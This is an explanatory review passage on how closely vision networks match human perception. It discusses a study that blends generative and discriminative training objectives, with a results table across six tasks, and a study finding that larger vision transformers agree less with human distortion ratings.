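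Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, varied only the objective. They used the fact that a classifier's scores can serve both purposes. If f(x, y) is the score for label y on image x, the probability of the label depends on how f(x, y) compares with the other scores. The probability of the image is proportional to

Σ_y exp f(x, y),

which depends on how high the scores are overall. Suppose one image scores 6 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", and another scores 2 and −3. The network is equally sure that both are cats, because the difference is 5 each time, but it treats the first image as about 55 times as likely to occur.

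Training then maximised a mixture of the two objectives,

α · (generative) + (1 − α) · (discriminative),

after scaling them to have comparable influence. An α of 0 gives an ordinary classifier and an α of 1 a purely generative model. The team trained 11 versions across this range and compared them with people on six tasks.

| Task | Most human-like α | Result there |
|---|---|---|
| Judging which distorted image patches look alike | 0.6 | Highest score on choosing the closer patch; 57.5 on noticing differences, against 58.4 for the best classifier from earlier work |
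| Judging how glossy a surface looks | 0.5 | Closer to people than two earlier models, one generative and one discriminative |
| Matching the spread of people's answers on unclear images | 0.8 | Closest match to the human spread |
| Making the same errors on altered images | 0.5 to 0.6 | Better than either extreme, but below large image generators |
| Choosing shape over texture | 0.5 to 0.6 | Shape bias near 70%, against about 96% for people |
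| Relying on the image regions people mark | 0.3 | Better than either extreme |

Chang Ortega and colleagues conclude that human-like vision requires a balance of the generative and discriminative objectives. The gloss result supports their criticism of earlier comparisons. A previous study had found a generative model more human-like than a classifier, but when they held the design constant, the purely discriminative version did better than the purely generative one, and a mixture did best.

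A purely generative model should be expected to do badly on any task that depends on categories, because it never learns to name anything. Adding some generative training to a classifier made it more human-like on all six tasks, which is more informative. The shape result is less clear than it appears in the table, because shape bias kept rising with α. An intermediate α scored best because the score combined accuracy and shape bias, and the team considered the purely generative model's shape bias too unreliable to interpret.

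The reason the mixture helps is uncertain. Chang Ortega and colleagues think generative training rewards a network for representing whole, coherent objects. But they also cite evidence that blurring the images given to an ordinary classifier reproduces part of generative models' advantage, so some of the benefit could come from relying less on fine detail. The best mixture also varied from 0.3 to 0.8, so no single version was the most human-like at everything.

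*Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues, 2025) found that larger vision transformers agreed less with people's judgments of image distortion, the opposite of what the convergence argument would suggest. The team took transformers trained to classify images from a large public collection, and used 25 photographs, each distorted in 24 ways at five strengths. People had rated how bad each distortion looked. The team measured how far each distortion moved a network's final representation and correlated these distances with the ratings.

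Transformers agreed less with people if they were larger, had seen each training image more often, or had higher ImageNet accuracy. Stronger augmentation also reduced agreement. Increasing the number of different training images from 1.3 million to 13 million made little difference to agreement when the total number of images shown stayed the same.

This is a fair test of whether a network registers visible differences as people do, but a poor test of how it represents objects. A classifier should give the same answer for a clean photograph of a dog and a noisy one, and removing the noise from the final layer is a good way to achieve that. People also recognise the dog in the noisy photograph immediately, but they still see the noise. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues measured only the final output, and an earlier layer of the same transformer might match people's ratings better.

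Larger networks did no better in the odd-one-out comparisons either, but changing the training objective changed the results, as it did in Chang Ortega and colleagues' experiment. For the kinds of networks tested so far, the training objective therefore predicts how human-like a network is better than its size does.
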